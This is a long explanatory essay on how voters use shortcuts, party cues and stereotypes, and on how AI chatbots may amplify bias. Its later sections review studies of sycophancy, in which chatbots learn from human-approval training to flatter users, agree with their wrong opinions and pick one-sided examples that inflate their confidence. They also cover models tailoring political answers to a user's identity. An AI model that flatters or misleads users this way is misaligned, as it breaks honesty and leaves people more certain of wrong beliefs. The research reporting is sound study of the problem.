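Party cues can also mislead sophisticated voters. In one experiment, some participants saw a general-election candidate from the other party who was very liberal on some issues and very conservative on others. Relying on party cues raised sophisticated voters' chance of a correct vote from about 55 to 81 per cent when the candidate was a conventional moderate, but lowered it from 77 to 58 per cent when the candidate held this mix of views.

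### What counts as a correct vote

These results depend on knowing which vote was correct. Lau, Andersen and Redlawsk (2008), in *An Exploration of Correct Voting in Recent U.S. Presidential Elections*, describe two ways to determine this. One is to ask the voters themselves. After voting in a mock primary, participants read everything available about two of the candidates, and about two-thirds then said they would keep their original choice.

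The other way is to calculate the correct vote from the voter's own values. In the mock campaign, a topic counted as important to a participant if they had looked it up for at least two candidates. Each candidate got a score from −1 to +1 on each important topic, and the correct vote was for the candidate with the highest average.

Suppose a voter cares about crime and endorsements. Candidate A disagrees with her somewhat on crime (−0.5) but has the support of a union she likes (+1), so A's average is 0.25. Candidate B agrees with her entirely on crime (+1) but has the support of a group she dislikes (−1), so B's average is 0. She votes correctly if she picks A.

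Researchers can make a similar calculation from an ordinary election survey if they can reasonably estimate where the candidates stand. In 1997 Lau and Redlawsk used national surveys to estimate that about 75 per cent of voters in recent US presidential elections had voted correctly. In a two-candidate race, random guessing would be correct 50 per cent of the time, so half the voters always choosing correctly and the other half guessing would also produce 75 per cent.

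Researchers can't know what someone would have chosen with information they never had, but they can compare their calculation with voters' own second thoughts. The two measures agreed for just over 74 per cent of participants in the mock elections. If they were unrelated and each counted two-thirds of votes as correct, they would agree 56 per cent of the time. The calculation therefore partly reflects voters' second thoughts, but it isn't accurate enough to show that a particular person voted wrongly.

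Voters' reconsidered choices are also an imperfect measure. People who have just picked a candidate may not want to admit a mistake, in which case the two-thirds figure is too high. Learning more can also change what voters care about, but the calculation treats their values as fixed.

The calculation also treats party and endorsements as reasons in their own right. A Democrat who votes for the Democrat because of the label gets some credit for that, whatever the candidate's policies. This probably makes the 75 per cent estimate too generous. It should also make heuristics look better than they are, which makes the worse results of novices who relied on them more striking.

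The measure is more useful for comparing elections. Correct voting was more common in years with two serious candidates than in years with a prominent third, and when the candidates were further apart ideologically, as one would expect if the measure captures something real. Lau and colleagues also found that voters were more likely to choose correctly where the presidential campaigns were more active, and less likely where the ballot had more high-profile statewide races. Voters facing 79 contests may therefore find it harder to choose correctly.

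### When an endorsement is enough

The best-known evidence in favour of shortcuts is Arthur Lupia's study of California's insurance measures, *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias* (1994). The measures were long and technical, and insurers, trial lawyers and consumer groups supported different ones. Lupia surveyed 339 voters as they left polling places in Los Angeles County. He asked them what the measures contained and which ones the insurance industry supported.

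Voters who knew only the insurance industry's position voted much like well-informed voters, but those who knew neither that position nor the details of the measures did not. Proposition 103, which ordered a 20 per cent cut in insurance rates and was opposed by insurers, was the only measure to pass, with 51 per cent of the vote.

Lupia's survey could not show that knowing the industry's position caused people to vote as they did. Those who knew it may have followed the campaign more closely in ways his questions didn't measure. The measures were also unusually easy to judge by their supporters, since most drivers have a clear idea of what insurance companies want. And voting as well-informed voters do is not the same as voting by one's own values, though the two should often coincide.

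Endorsements from less familiar groups can mislead voters. David Broockman, Aaron Kaufman and Gabriel Lenz (2024) showed people how real interest groups had rated their own representatives in Congress. A voter who favours redistribution should think less of a representative praised by an economically conservative group. But many participants wrongly inferred that the group shared their views, and they approved of the representative more. The researchers called this "heuristic projection". A voter on the fortieth line of the ballot, reading endorsements from taxpayers' associations and neighbourhood alliances, could easily make the same mistake.

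### Judging competence from a face

Judging candidates by appearance is the standard example used against shortcuts. In *Inferences of Competence from Faces Predict Election Outcomes* (2005), the psychologist Alexander Todorov and colleagues showed people photographs of the winner and runner-up in American congressional races and asked which of the two looked more competent. They left out the answers of anyone who recognised a face. The candidate whom most people judged more competent had won 71.6 per cent of the Senate races and 66.8 per cent of the House races. When people saw the photographs for only one second, their judgements still matched the result in 67.6 per cent of Senate races.

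Children can also pick election winners from their faces. John Antonakis and Olaf Dalgas (2009) asked Swiss children which of two strangers they would choose as captain of their boat. The strangers were candidates in French parliamentary elections, and the children picked the winner about 71 per cent of the time.

Guessing would pick the winner in half of these elections, and the better-looking candidate may also have had other advantages, so these figures do not show that looks decide 70 per cent of elections. Matthew Atkinson, Ryan Enos and Seth Hill (2009) found that parties tend to run challengers with more competent-looking faces in races they have a better chance of winning. After allowing for this, they estimated that a Senate challenger's face moved the vote by about 4 percentage points among independents and by 1 to 3 points among partisans. The effect was not large enough to change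 the winner in any of the 99 Senate races they studied.

The effect does seem to be real, though. Shortly before actual elections, Douglas Ahler and colleagues (2017) randomly gave voters ballots with or without photographs, and the photographs increased support for the better-looking candidates. In general elections the photographs affected only voters with little political knowledge, but in primaries they affected even knowledgeable voters and strong partisans. Lau and Redlawsk had raised the idea of printing photographs on American ballots, like those already shown on Brazil's voting machines, but they warned that more cues might mainly help people who already knew a lot.

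A voter who compares candidates by asking a chatbot for a written summary may never see their faces. That could reduce the influence of looks, at least on people who would otherwise have chosen from a leaflet or a television advertisement.

### Stereotypes of candidates and of parties

Voters can stereotype candidates even without a photograph, because a name often reveals a candidate's gender and sometimes suggests their race. In an experiment within a 1994 Los Angeles Times poll, the political scientist Monika McDermott found that people took female and Black candidates to be more liberal than otherwise identical white men. Such assumptions can help or hurt a candidate, depending on the voter. Susanne Schwarz and Alexander Coppock (2022) combined 67 experiments with invented candidates and found that being a woman raised a candidate's support by about 2 percentage points on average. So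 people may hold stereotypes about women in politics without being less willing to vote for them.

Voters also stereotype the parties' supporters, often very inaccurately. Ahler and Gaurav Sood (2018) found that Americans on average thought 38 per cent of Republicans earned over $250,000 a year, when about 2 per cent did. They thought 32 per cent of Democrats were lesbian, gay, bisexual or transgender, when about 6 per cent were.

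Everyday language may contribute to such errors. A generic is a claim about a group that gives no quantity, such as "Democrats want open borders". Novoa and colleagues (2023) found in *Generically partisan* that people accept a generic about a party if it is true of more of that party's supporters than of the other's, even when they think it is true of well under half. If 30 per cent of Democrats and 5 per cent of Republicans hold some view, many people will accept the statement "Democrats hold this view", and someone who hears it may conclude that most Democrats do.

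In another of their studies, people tended to remember politicians' statements as generics, whether or not the originals were. When 422 participants read new political information, generic wording led them to see a bigger gap between the parties than more precise wording did. The experiments measured beliefs about the parties and not votes, but voters rely on such beliefs when they use a party label to guess a candidate's positions.

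Chatbots learn from text that is full of generics, and they produce more of them when they summarise what each party wants. They may also absorb stereotypes of candidates. For *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025), Cen, Ilyas and colleagues put over 12,000 questions to 12 systems almost daily from July to November 2024. Most ran on versions of OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini, all now long out of date. Some questions were about which presidential candidate was the most decisive, most compassionate and so on.

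The models often declined to choose, but when they did choose, they tended to link Donald Trump with "divisive" and "corrupt" and Kamala Harris with "compassionate" and "honorable". After Harris replaced Joe Biden as the Democratic nominee, the models mentioned Biden less. His share of "compassionate" and "likable" went almost entirely to Harris, but his share of "competent", "decisive" and "qualified" went mostly to Trump.

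That looks like the familiar stereotype of women as kind and men as capable. But Biden's share of "authoritative" and "strategic" also went to Harris. Trump and Harris differ in many ways besides gender, so comparing two famous people can't show which traits the models would associate with an unknown woman running for the water board.

### How a model can pass a bias back to people

People might in turn pick up any biases that models learn from them. Glickman and Sharot (2024) tested this in several experiments in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*. In the main one, 50 people saw sets of 12 faces, each set for half a second, and judged whether the faces were sadder or happier on average. Half of the sets were sadder, but participants called 53 per cent of all sets sad.

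The researchers then trained an image-recognition program on these 5,000 judgements, and it called 65 per cent of new sets sad. The program's design did not cause this bias, since the program was 96 per cent accurate when they trained it on the true answers instead.

The bias grew because people's judgements were inconsistent. If training labels are random, except that 53 per cent of them are "sad", the faces contain no useful information about the labels. A program's best strategy is then to answer "sad" every time, which will be right 53 per cent of the time. A program trained on such labels did call every set of faces sad. When the labels were accurate but had the same small tilt towards "sad", the program's bias stayed at 3 per cent.

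Next, 50 new people judged sets of faces alone and called 49.9 per cent of the sets sad. They then did 300 trials with the program, and on each one they gave their own answer, saw the program's and could change their mind. The share of sets they called sad before seeing the program's answer rose steadily, from 50.7 per cent in the first block of trials to 61.4 per cent in the last, as they learned the program's bias and applied it to new faces.

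For comparison, the researchers replaced the program with people who had studied the first group's answers. These people called about 55 per cent of sets sad, so they passed on a small bias without enlarging it. Participants who saw their answers did not become more biased. In two further versions, the researchers misled participants about whether the answers came from a person or an AI.

| Source of the answers | What participants were told | Changed their answer after a disagreement | Bias over time |
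|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 33% | Rose to 61% "sad" |
| AI | Person | 17% | Rose to 55% "sad" |
| People | AI | 32% | Rose to 55% "sad" |
| People | Person | 11% | No clear rise |

People were almost three times as likely to defer to the same human answers when they believed an AI had produced them. The AI label served as a heuristic, much like an endorsement.

In a second experiment, an accurate AI improved people's judgements. The 120 participants estimated what percentage of dots on a screen were moving to the right. Their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points while they worked with an algorithm that was always correct. An algorithm that overestimated the percentage by about 25 points raised their own estimates. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, but the two had influenced them equally.

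The final experiment used Stable Diffusion, a popular program that generates images from written descriptions. When the researchers asked it for pictures of a financial manager, 85 per cent showed white men. In the United States, only about 44 per cent of financial managers are men of any race. Participants picked the person most likely to be a financial manager from photographs of six people of different races and genders. They did this before and after seeing some of the generated pictures for a second and a half each. They chose the white man 32 per cent of the time before and 38 per cent after. Another group, who saw abstract patterns instead, showed no such increase.

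None of these tasks was political. The image experiment comes closest, because judging who looks like a financial manager is similar to judging who looks like a governor. Repeatedly seeing AI-generated pictures of "a senator" might therefore affect which candidates voters think look like senators, though this is speculation.

There are also reasons to expect a weaker effect in politics. Participants judged hundreds of sets of faces in a row and had no strong feelings about the answers, whereas voters judge few candidates and often favor one side. The AI label may also work differently in politics, since Zoizner and colleagues found that Americans trusted "AI News" about as little as the opposing party's outlets. Glickman and Sharot followed the bias from people to a program and on to new people, but did not train another program on the new people's answers, so it is unknown whether the bias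 would keep growing with each round.

### Answers that depend on who is asking

A chatbot may also apply stereotypes to its user. Cen and colleagues asked each of their election questions in 22 forms, some of which began with a statement such as "I am Hispanic" or "I am a Republican". They measured how much the answers differed in meaning, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (unrelated).

Every model's answers varied with the user's stated identity, typically by about 0.08. Gemini 1.0 Pro's answers varied most and GPT-4's generally least. GPT-4o's answers changed more with the user's party than with race or gender, and changed least when the user said "I am White". Answers about the candidates changed more than answers about how the election worked. Part of the variation was noise, because the models' answers also drifted from day to day when the question stayed the same.

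In one example from August 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet described the American healthcare debate to different users. For a self-described Democrat, it began with expanding access and mentioned public insurance for everyone. For a Republican, it began with reducing government involvement and mentioned health savings accounts and limits on lawsuits. For someone who did not identify as a man or a woman, it added women's reproductive rights. The three answers did not contradict each other, but each gave a different impression of what the debate was about.

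A model may infer people's race from how they write, even though they rarely state it before asking about healthcare. In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) tested two models that anyone can download, Llama 3 (70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model) and Qwen3 (32 billion). They took real conversations between 1,396 people and various chatbots and added a yes-or-no question to the end of each. Some questions were about politically charged facts, for instance on climate change, where the right answer is the same for everyone.

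Both models' answers varied with the user's gender, ethnicity and age, and Qwen3's varied more on the political questions. They leaned conservative for older users and liberal for younger ones. The average shifts by gender and ethnicity were small, moving a 50 per cent chance of answering "yes" by two or three points at most. The earlier conversations differed in subject as well as style, so the models may have been responding partly to what people had talked about.

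Tailored answers could reduce amplification in one way and increase it in another. If a chatbot leans one way for older users and the other way for younger ones, some of its errors will cancel out across the electorate, which is better than everyone getting the same wrong answer. But a conservative pensioner and a liberal student would each get an answer tilted towards what they probably already thought, without seeing the answer the other got.

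## Motivated reasoning and chatbots that agree with their users

Motivated reasoning means weighing evidence so as to reach a conclusion one already favours. In *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, Taber and Lodge (2006) tested for it in two nearly identical experiments on gun control and affirmative action, with 262 students at Stony Brook University in New York.

In one task, students saw a board of 16 hidden arguments about gun control, each labelled with its source, such as the National Rifle Association or Citizens Against Handguns. They could open eight, and had instructions to be even-handed because they would have to explain the issue to other students. Even so, the most politically knowledgeable third of students took 70 to 75 per cent of their arguments from groups on their own side. Knowledgeable opponents of stricter gun control, for example, opened about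 six arguments from their own side and two from the other.

In the other task, students could not choose what to read. They rated the strength of four arguments for a policy and four against it, and most found the arguments for their own side stronger. Students who knew a lot or felt strongly also spent 25 to 50 per cent longer on arguments they disagreed with. In the second experiment, students wrote down their thoughts, which showed how they used the extra time. Opposing arguments prompted more thoughts, and nearly all of them were critical.

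After reading this balanced set of arguments, the most knowledgeable students held more extreme views, by about 27 per cent on affirmative action, while students who had treated the two sides evenly did not.

This kind of motivated reasoning is hard because finding fault with an unwelcome argument takes more time and knowledge than accepting a welcome one. That may be why the less knowledgeable students showed less bias. A chatbot that agrees with its user could find the faults for them, which might let people who know little about politics reason this way too.

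It is less clear that the students were irrational. Someone who has thought about gun control for years has some reason to doubt a new argument against their view. Taber and Lodge partly accept this, but reply that people who always read new evidence as support for their opinions can't learn from it.

The finding that balanced arguments made students more extreme is also less well supported than the rest. It comes from subgroups of about 40 students, and no comparison group answered the questions twice without reading arguments in between. Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock later ran three much larger survey experiments, on gun control, the minimum wage and the death penalty. People on both sides shifted their views toward the evidence they read.

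### Biased thinking or too little thinking

Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, argues that people often deliberate in ways that serve their group identity. One person's opinion about climate change has almost no effect on the climate, but an opinion their group rejects can lose them friends. It therefore makes sense for people to use their intelligence to defend the group's position, and those who reason well should be better at it.

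In a 2013 study, Kahan gave 1,750 American adults the Cognitive Reflection Test and then asked them how well it measured open-mindedness. Some had read that people who accept climate change score higher on it, and others had read that climate sceptics do. Liberals and conservatives both rated the test more highly when they had read that their own side scored higher, and the people with the highest scores showed this bias most.

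Kahan and colleagues found a similar pattern with numbers. They told participants that 223 patients who used a new skin cream got better and 75 got worse, while 107 patients who did not use it got better and 21 got worse. Patients who used the cream did worse overall, as 75 per cent of them got better, compared with 84 per cent of the others. But the cream looks effective at first, because 223 is the biggest number.

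The researchers then labeled the same kind of table as data on crime in cities that had or had not banned concealed handguns. Partisans who were good with numbers were 45 percentage points more likely to get the right answer when it suited their politics than when it didn't. Among those who were bad with numbers, the gap was 25 points.

The psychologists Gordon Pennycook and David Rand argue instead that people fall for falsehoods mostly because they do not stop to think. In *Lazy, Not Biased* (2019), they showed 3,446 people true and false news headlines. Those who did better on the Cognitive Reflection Test were better at telling true headlines from false ones, even when the headlines favoured their own side. On Kahan's account, reflective people should have been especially good at talking themselves into believing false headlines they liked.

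The two accounts disagree about what more deliberation does, so the best evidence comes from experiments that change how much people deliberate. Bence Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2020) had people judge headlines quickly while memorising a pattern, and then again with no time limit or distraction. On the second attempt they believed fewer false headlines, whether or not the headlines suited their politics. Later research has also cast doubt on Kahan's result with numbers. Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and Rand (2023) found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large, representative American sample.

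Some of the evidence for motivated reasoning may have another explanation. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand point out that a Democrat and a Republican may judge the same study differently because they started with different factual beliefs, even if neither is protecting an identity.

Fabricated headlines are an easy case for deliberation because a moment's thought is often enough to see that they are absurd. Arguments about gun control are rarely so easy to dismiss. The evidence that thinking harder makes partisans more biased is now weak, but that doesn't mean thinking harder makes them fair. In Tappin and McKay's experiments, extra effort did not reduce the influence of party cues.

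A chatbot that agrees with everyone would be a problem on either account. If Kahan is right, it gives partisans better arguments for positions they hold out of loyalty. If Pennycook and Rand are right, it removes a reason to stop and think. This effect would be stronger if users fall into cognitive surrender, which means adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny.

### How chatbots learn to agree

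Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy. The usual test adds a wrong opinion to a factual question. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, for example, researchers asked a model each question with and without a wrong suggestion such as "I think the answer is X". This separates errors caused by the user's opinion, which appear only when the suggestion is included, from errors the model makes either way, perhaps because it doesn't know the answer. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, cite a 2025 study in which models from seven families went along with users' wrong opinions 64 per cent of the time on average.

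Chatbots' tendency to agree with their users probably comes largely from training on human approval, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. A model writes several answers to the same question, and people mark the ones they prefer. A second model learns to predict these preferences, and the developer adjusts the first model so that its answers get high predicted scores. If people slightly prefer answers that agree with them, the second model will learn to score agreement highly, and this will train the first model to agree even if nobody intends it. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o excessively flattering, and said it had given too much weight to users' short-term feedback.

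Approval may not be the only reason chatbots agree with their users. Batista and Griffiths note that a model might treat a user's theory as a request for supporting examples, or continue the text in the way that best fits what the user has written.

### How agreement can mislead a rational user

Batista and Griffiths argue that a sycophantic chatbot can mislead even an unbiased user through the examples it picks. Their user is a Bayesian, someone who updates beliefs exactly as probability theory requires.

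Suppose 100 voters want to know whether a council member usually sides with landlords or with tenants. They all assume that the member votes with the favoured side 70 per cent of the time, and one news story has left each of them 60 per cent sure that the member favours landlords.

1. Each tells the chatbot a guess. Batista and Griffiths assume that people name a hypothesis as often as they believe it, so 60 voters say "landlords" and 40 say "tenants".
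2. The chatbot gives each voter one example, drawn as if her guess were true. Of the 60 who said "landlords", 42 hear about a vote for landlords. So do 12 of the 40 who said "tenants". In total, 54 voters hear about a vote for landlords and 46 about a vote for tenants.
3. Each voter updates as if the example were a random pick from the council's records. A vote for landlords raises her belief that the member favours landlords from 60 to 78 per cent. A vote for tenants lowers it to 39 per cent.
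4. The average belief across the 100 voters is now 0.54 × 78 + 0.46 × 39, which is 60 per cent, exactly where it began.

The same thing happens with any set of hypotheses. Write p(h) for the user's belief in hypothesis h before seeing an example d, and p(d|h) for the chance of that example if h is true. After seeing the example, the user's belief is

p(h|d) = p(d|h) × p(h) ÷ Σ p(d|h′) × p(h′)

where the sum runs over every hypothesis h′. This sum is also the chance that a user sees example d at all, since users name h′ with probability p(h′) and the chatbot then picks d with probability p(d|h′). To get the average belief, multiply each new belief by the chance of the example that produced it. The sum cancels out and leaves p(d|h) × p(h). Adding this up over all possible examples gives p(h), the belief the user started with.

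The average stays the same even though individual voters' beliefs change. Suppose each voter sticks to her guess and gets ten examples, seven of which fit it. Those who guessed "landlords" are now 98 per cent sure they are right, and those who guessed "tenants" are 95 per cent sure. About as many voters are right as before, but almost all of them are now certain.

An unbiased chatbot would ignore the voter's guess and draw examples from the member's real record. If the member favours tenants, ten typical votes would cut a voter's belief that the member favours landlords from 60 to 5 per cent. With enough examples, every voter would settle on the hypothesis that best predicts the real record.

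Whether average belief stays the same depends on which hypothesis voters name in the first step. If all 100 named the likelier one, "landlords", a single example would raise their average belief in that hypothesis to 66 per cent, whether or not it was true. But under either assumption, the examples contain no information about the council member.

None of these voters wants the member to favour landlords. Their only mistake is to think the chatbot chose its examples without regard to what they had said. UNU's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* describes a separate mathematical argument in which Kartik Chandra and colleagues (2026) also conclude that a sycophantic chatbot can lead a perfectly rational person into delusion.

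### A test with number rules

Batista and Griffiths tested the argument by adapting a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. Wason told people that the sequence 2-4-6 followed a rule and asked them to discover it by proposing sequences of their own. Most people guessed something like "even numbers going up by two" and then tried sequences that fitted their guess, such as 8-10-12. The real rule was only that the numbers increased, so these sequences kept fitting it too, and people became sure of a rule that was too narrow.

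In the 2026 version, 557 people recruited online played the game with OpenAI's GPT-5.1, and the rule was that all three numbers were even. Players saw 2-4-6, guessed the rule and said how likely they were to be right, from 0 to 100. The chatbot then gave them another sequence, and after three rounds the game ended. Everyone played with one of five versions of the chatbot. Four of them gave these results:

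| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| To contradict the player's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| To fit the player's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| No instructions (default chatbot) | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

People who saw random sequences found the rule five times as often as those who used the default chatbot. Most of them still failed, but they had largely stopped believing their wrong guesses. Nearly all users of the default chatbot also failed, and they ended up slightly more confident than when they began.

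The fifth version had instructions to be enthusiastic and make the player feel clever, and 11.8 per cent of its users found the rule. That is no worse than the default, which suggests that the examples, rather than the flattery, made users less likely to find the rule.

The evidence on contradiction is weaker. Players whose guesses the chatbot contradicted found the rule more often than those whose guesses it confirmed, but the gap of 5.7 percentage points was not statistically significant (p = 0.14). If the two kinds of feedback worked equally well, a gap at least that large would occur about one time in seven. Contradiction may have helped so little because each sequence was chosen to rule out one guess. A player who guesses "going up by two" and then sees 2-8-14 can switch to "going up by equal steps". A random sequence such as 28-4-16 rules out many wrong rules at once.

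Batista and Griffiths also call the default chatbot statistically equivalent to the one that confirmed guesses. But when comparing discovery rates, they counted any difference under 11.9 percentage points as equivalent, a margin twice the default chatbot's own rate. The similar changes in confidence are better evidence that the two chatbots behave alike.

Dropout was also higher in the group that saw random sequences, where 16.1 per cent never gave a final confidence rating, compared with 1.8 per cent of those whose guesses the chatbot confirmed. Random sequences were probably more frustrating, and if the people who gave up were stuck, the 29.5 per cent success rate is too high. Still, if a sixth of the group had left without finding the rule, the true rate would be about 25 per cent, far above the 5.9 per cent for the default chatbot.

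### Political opinions and personal quarrels

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, tested how agreeable chatbots affect political opinions in three experiments with 3,285 Americans. Hedrih (2026) describes the experiments in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*. In the first, 1,083 people had a short conversation with GPT-4o. Some discussed gun control with a chatbot told to validate their views, one told to question them, or one given no special instructions. The rest talked about cats and dogs. The second experiment used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

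Talking to a chatbot that agreed with them made people's opinions more extreme and more certain, while talking to one that disagreed made their opinions less so. People preferred the agreeable chatbot and thought it was unbiased, but they thought the disagreeable one was highly biased.

The third experiment, with GPT-5, Claude and Gemini, tested the effects of facts and validation separately. Some chatbots supplied facts on one side of the issue, and others only agreed or disagreed. Opinions became more extreme mainly because of the one-sided facts, while people's enjoyment came mainly from the validation. This fits the number-rule experiment, where the selection of examples also mattered more than the praise. A chatbot with a cool, neutral tone could therefore still push people towards extremes.

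Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied everyday conflicts in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first gave 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They chose only posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong. The models sided with the writer in 51 per cent of cases.

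In the study's most realistic experiment, 800 people discussed a quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. Those with the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale. They were about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends, yet they trusted the chatbot more and were keener to use it again.

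Cheng and colleagues reported two of the experiments in a preprint in October 2025. The version published in *Science* in March 2026 adds a third, in which 801 people read advice supposedly from either a person or an AI. They trusted the "AI" advice less, but it influenced them just as much. In Glickman and Sharot's experiments on faces, by contrast, people deferred more to answers labelled as AI, so the label's effect evidently depends on the task.

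The experiment compared a chatbot that agreed with its user to one that criticised them, and the criticism may have made people more apologetic than they would have been on their own. The researchers considered a neutral version but found that people often took neutral replies as approval. Without a neutral version, the experiment can't separate the effect of agreement from the effect of criticism.

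### Models that mirror their users' politics

The wording of a question may be enough for a chatbot to detect a user's politics and agree with them. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on contentious issues in the United States, Britain and Australia. In one test, they asked the same question in each side's vocabulary, using "undocumented migrants" or "illegal immigrants", for example. The models' positions differed between the two versions by an average of 0.74 points on a five-point scale.

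The seven models that anyone can download switched from one side of the issue to the other in 16.9 per cent of these pairs, compared with 4.2 per cent for the three commercial models. When the commercial models had to pick from fixed answers, GPT-6 Luna switched sides in 20.9 per cent of pairs, but Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so in less than 1 per cent.

Building a political assumption into the question moved the models' answers further, by 1.14 points on average. For instance, an immigration question might mention pressure on public services or contributions to economic growth. Some of this shift is probably harmless, since a model asked about public services should discuss them.

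The researchers also told models about the user before asking neutral questions. Stated ideology affected the answers, while race, gender, age and education made little difference. Claude Haiku 5.5's answers to liberals and conservatives differed by 0.61 points and GPT-6 Luna's by 0.68, while the downloadable models' gaps ranged from 0.83 to 1.48. A voter like Mia Taylor, who makes her politics clear, can therefore expect an answer that leans toward her views.

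Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, may help explain how chatbots come to agree with their users. Using 190,491 tweets by members of Congress, Tam found a pattern of internal activity in Llama 3.1 8B, a small downloadable model, that distinguishes Republican from Democratic text. When Tam strengthened the pattern in one direction, the model completed "Medicare for All would" with praise for universal coverage. When Tam strengthened it in the other, the model wrote "a nightmare for taxpayers". The model also invented quotations from real politicians. Tam changed the pattern artificially, so it remains to be shown that a user's choice of words has the same effect.

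People who write with a chatbot's help may also pass this agreement on to others. In *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026) analysed millions of comments on Reddit's largest political forum from before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They scored each comment by how closely its phrases resembled those Democrats or Republicans use in Congress. After the release, liberal users' comments became more liberal and conservative users' comments became more conservative. The change was big enough to move a typical user into the most extreme 30 per cent of their own side.

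The comments also became less hostile. Ideological polarization (disagreement over positions) rose while affective polarization (dislike of the other side) fell, although the two usually rise together.

Wang and colleagues attribute the ideological change to sycophancy. Comments that were probably written with AI tended to echo the post they replied to, whichever side it was on. This softened replies to opponents but strengthened agreement among allies, and the second effect was larger. The shift was concentrated among people who had rarely commented before, whose writing also showed the most signs of AI help. But civility improved even in comments that people seem to have written themselves.

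The researchers could not see who used ChatGPT, so they inferred it from features such as a comment's length and how predictable its wording was. Their measure of ideology could also mislead, because if AI makes people write more like politicians, their comments could score as more partisan even though their opinions haven't changed.

### From number rules to political beliefs

A number rule differs from a political belief because it has a right answer, it doesn't affect people's friendships, and the players' only evidence about it was the chatbot's sequences. Batista and Griffiths think the effect on political beliefs could be weaker, because people hold them more firmly, or stronger, because developers train models so heavily to avoid giving offence.

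The voters most like the players are probably those with a vague impression and no other source. An agreeable chatbot can add little certainty for someone who is already 95 per cent sure about abortion, but it can add a lot for someone who half remembers that a candidate for judge is "soft on crime" and asks whether that is true.

The argument also depends on the chatbot fitting its evidence to the user's guess in political conversations, and on the user not noticing. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues provide some evidence for the first condition, although they tested only single questions and measured positions, not the choice of facts. Rathje and colleagues provide evidence for the second, since their participants thought the agreeable chatbot was unbiased. A user can avoid the problem by not giving a guess. "How has this judge ruled in criminal cases?" gives the chatbot much less to agree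 with than "Is this judge soft on crime?"

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Schwardmann, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against a large effect. In the experiment, 1,500 people received AI advice on 30 kinds of decision, both moral and non-moral, with and without a right answer. The AI was about as sycophantic as leading models. It flattered people and gave more points in favour of the option they already leaned towards. Yet on average its advice moved them away from their initial leanings, which most of the experts surveyed had not expected. Making the AI more sycophantic weakened this shift. The AI's agreement did move people towards their own opinions, but the useful information in its advice usually had a larger effect in the opposite direction.

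This conflicts with the other experiments less than it seems to. Rathje and colleagues instructed their chatbots to agree, and Cheng and colleagues compared agreement with criticism, so both show the effects of heavy sycophancy. Schwardmann's experiment comes closer to testing whether people are better off with an ordinary chatbot than without one, which is the comparison that matters for amplification. But few of its decisions can have involved party loyalty, and someone choosing how to invest may welcome a good counterargument more than someone defending a view on immigration.

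The studies conflict on what users want. People preferred the sycophantic chatbot in the experiments by Rathje, Cheng and their colleagues, but Schwardmann found no preference for more sycophancy and no sign that leading models are becoming more sycophantic. People may like being told they were right in a quarrel, or about gun control, but not want the same when they seek advice on a decision they still have to make. Choosing how to vote is such a decision, but for many people it is also a chance to hear that their side is right.

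## Accepting an AI answer without checking it

A chatbot that flatters its users or picks one-sided facts does the most harm to those who don't check what it tells them. Psychologists had reason to expect that people would do little checking long before chatbots existed. In 1984 Susan Fiske and Shelley Taylor described people as "cognitive misers", who avoid mental effort when they can. In the 1990s Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied a form of this tendency among people who work with automated aids, such as pilots with flight computers, and named it automation bias. A pilot may miss a failing engine because the computer raised no alarm, or may follow the computer's wrong advice even though the other instruments contradict it.

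Cognitive surrender is a newer and broader idea. Shaw and Nave (2026) introduced the term in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* and contrast it with offloading, in which people hand over a defined task but keep control of the reasoning. For example, a voter who asks a chatbot what a water bond would cost each household, and then decides whether the water is worth it, has offloaded some arithmetic. If the voter instead asks whether to support the bond and votes accordingly, they have surrendered the decision.

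Hardly anyone checks a calculator, so not checking an answer isn't in itself surrender. It is surrender if the user has also stopped thinking about the question they wanted the answer for.

### An assistant that is secretly right or wrong

Shaw and Nave gave people seven problems from a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the intuitive answer is wrong. In their first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could open a chat window to OpenAI's GPT-4o at any time. For each problem, hidden instructions made the assistant give either the correct answer or the intuitive wrong one, chosen at random, and it explained both with equal confidence.

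People opened the chat with the AI assistant on just over half of the problems. When they did, they adopted 93 per cent of its correct answers and 80 per cent of its wrong ones. Access to the assistant therefore raised accuracy by about 25 percentage points when it was right and lowered accuracy by about 15 when it was wrong. It also raised average confidence from 65 to 77 per cent, and people who happened to get more wrong answers from it were not significantly less confident.

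The 80 per cent figure overstates how much people deferred to the assistant. Its wrong answers were the ones people tend to give anyway, so some users were only agreeing with a mistake they had already made. Users consulted the assistant and followed its wrong answer on about 42 per cent of the problems where it was wrong, but accuracy on those problems fell by only 14 points. So in about two-thirds of the cases where users followed a wrong answer, they would probably have been wrong without the assistant.

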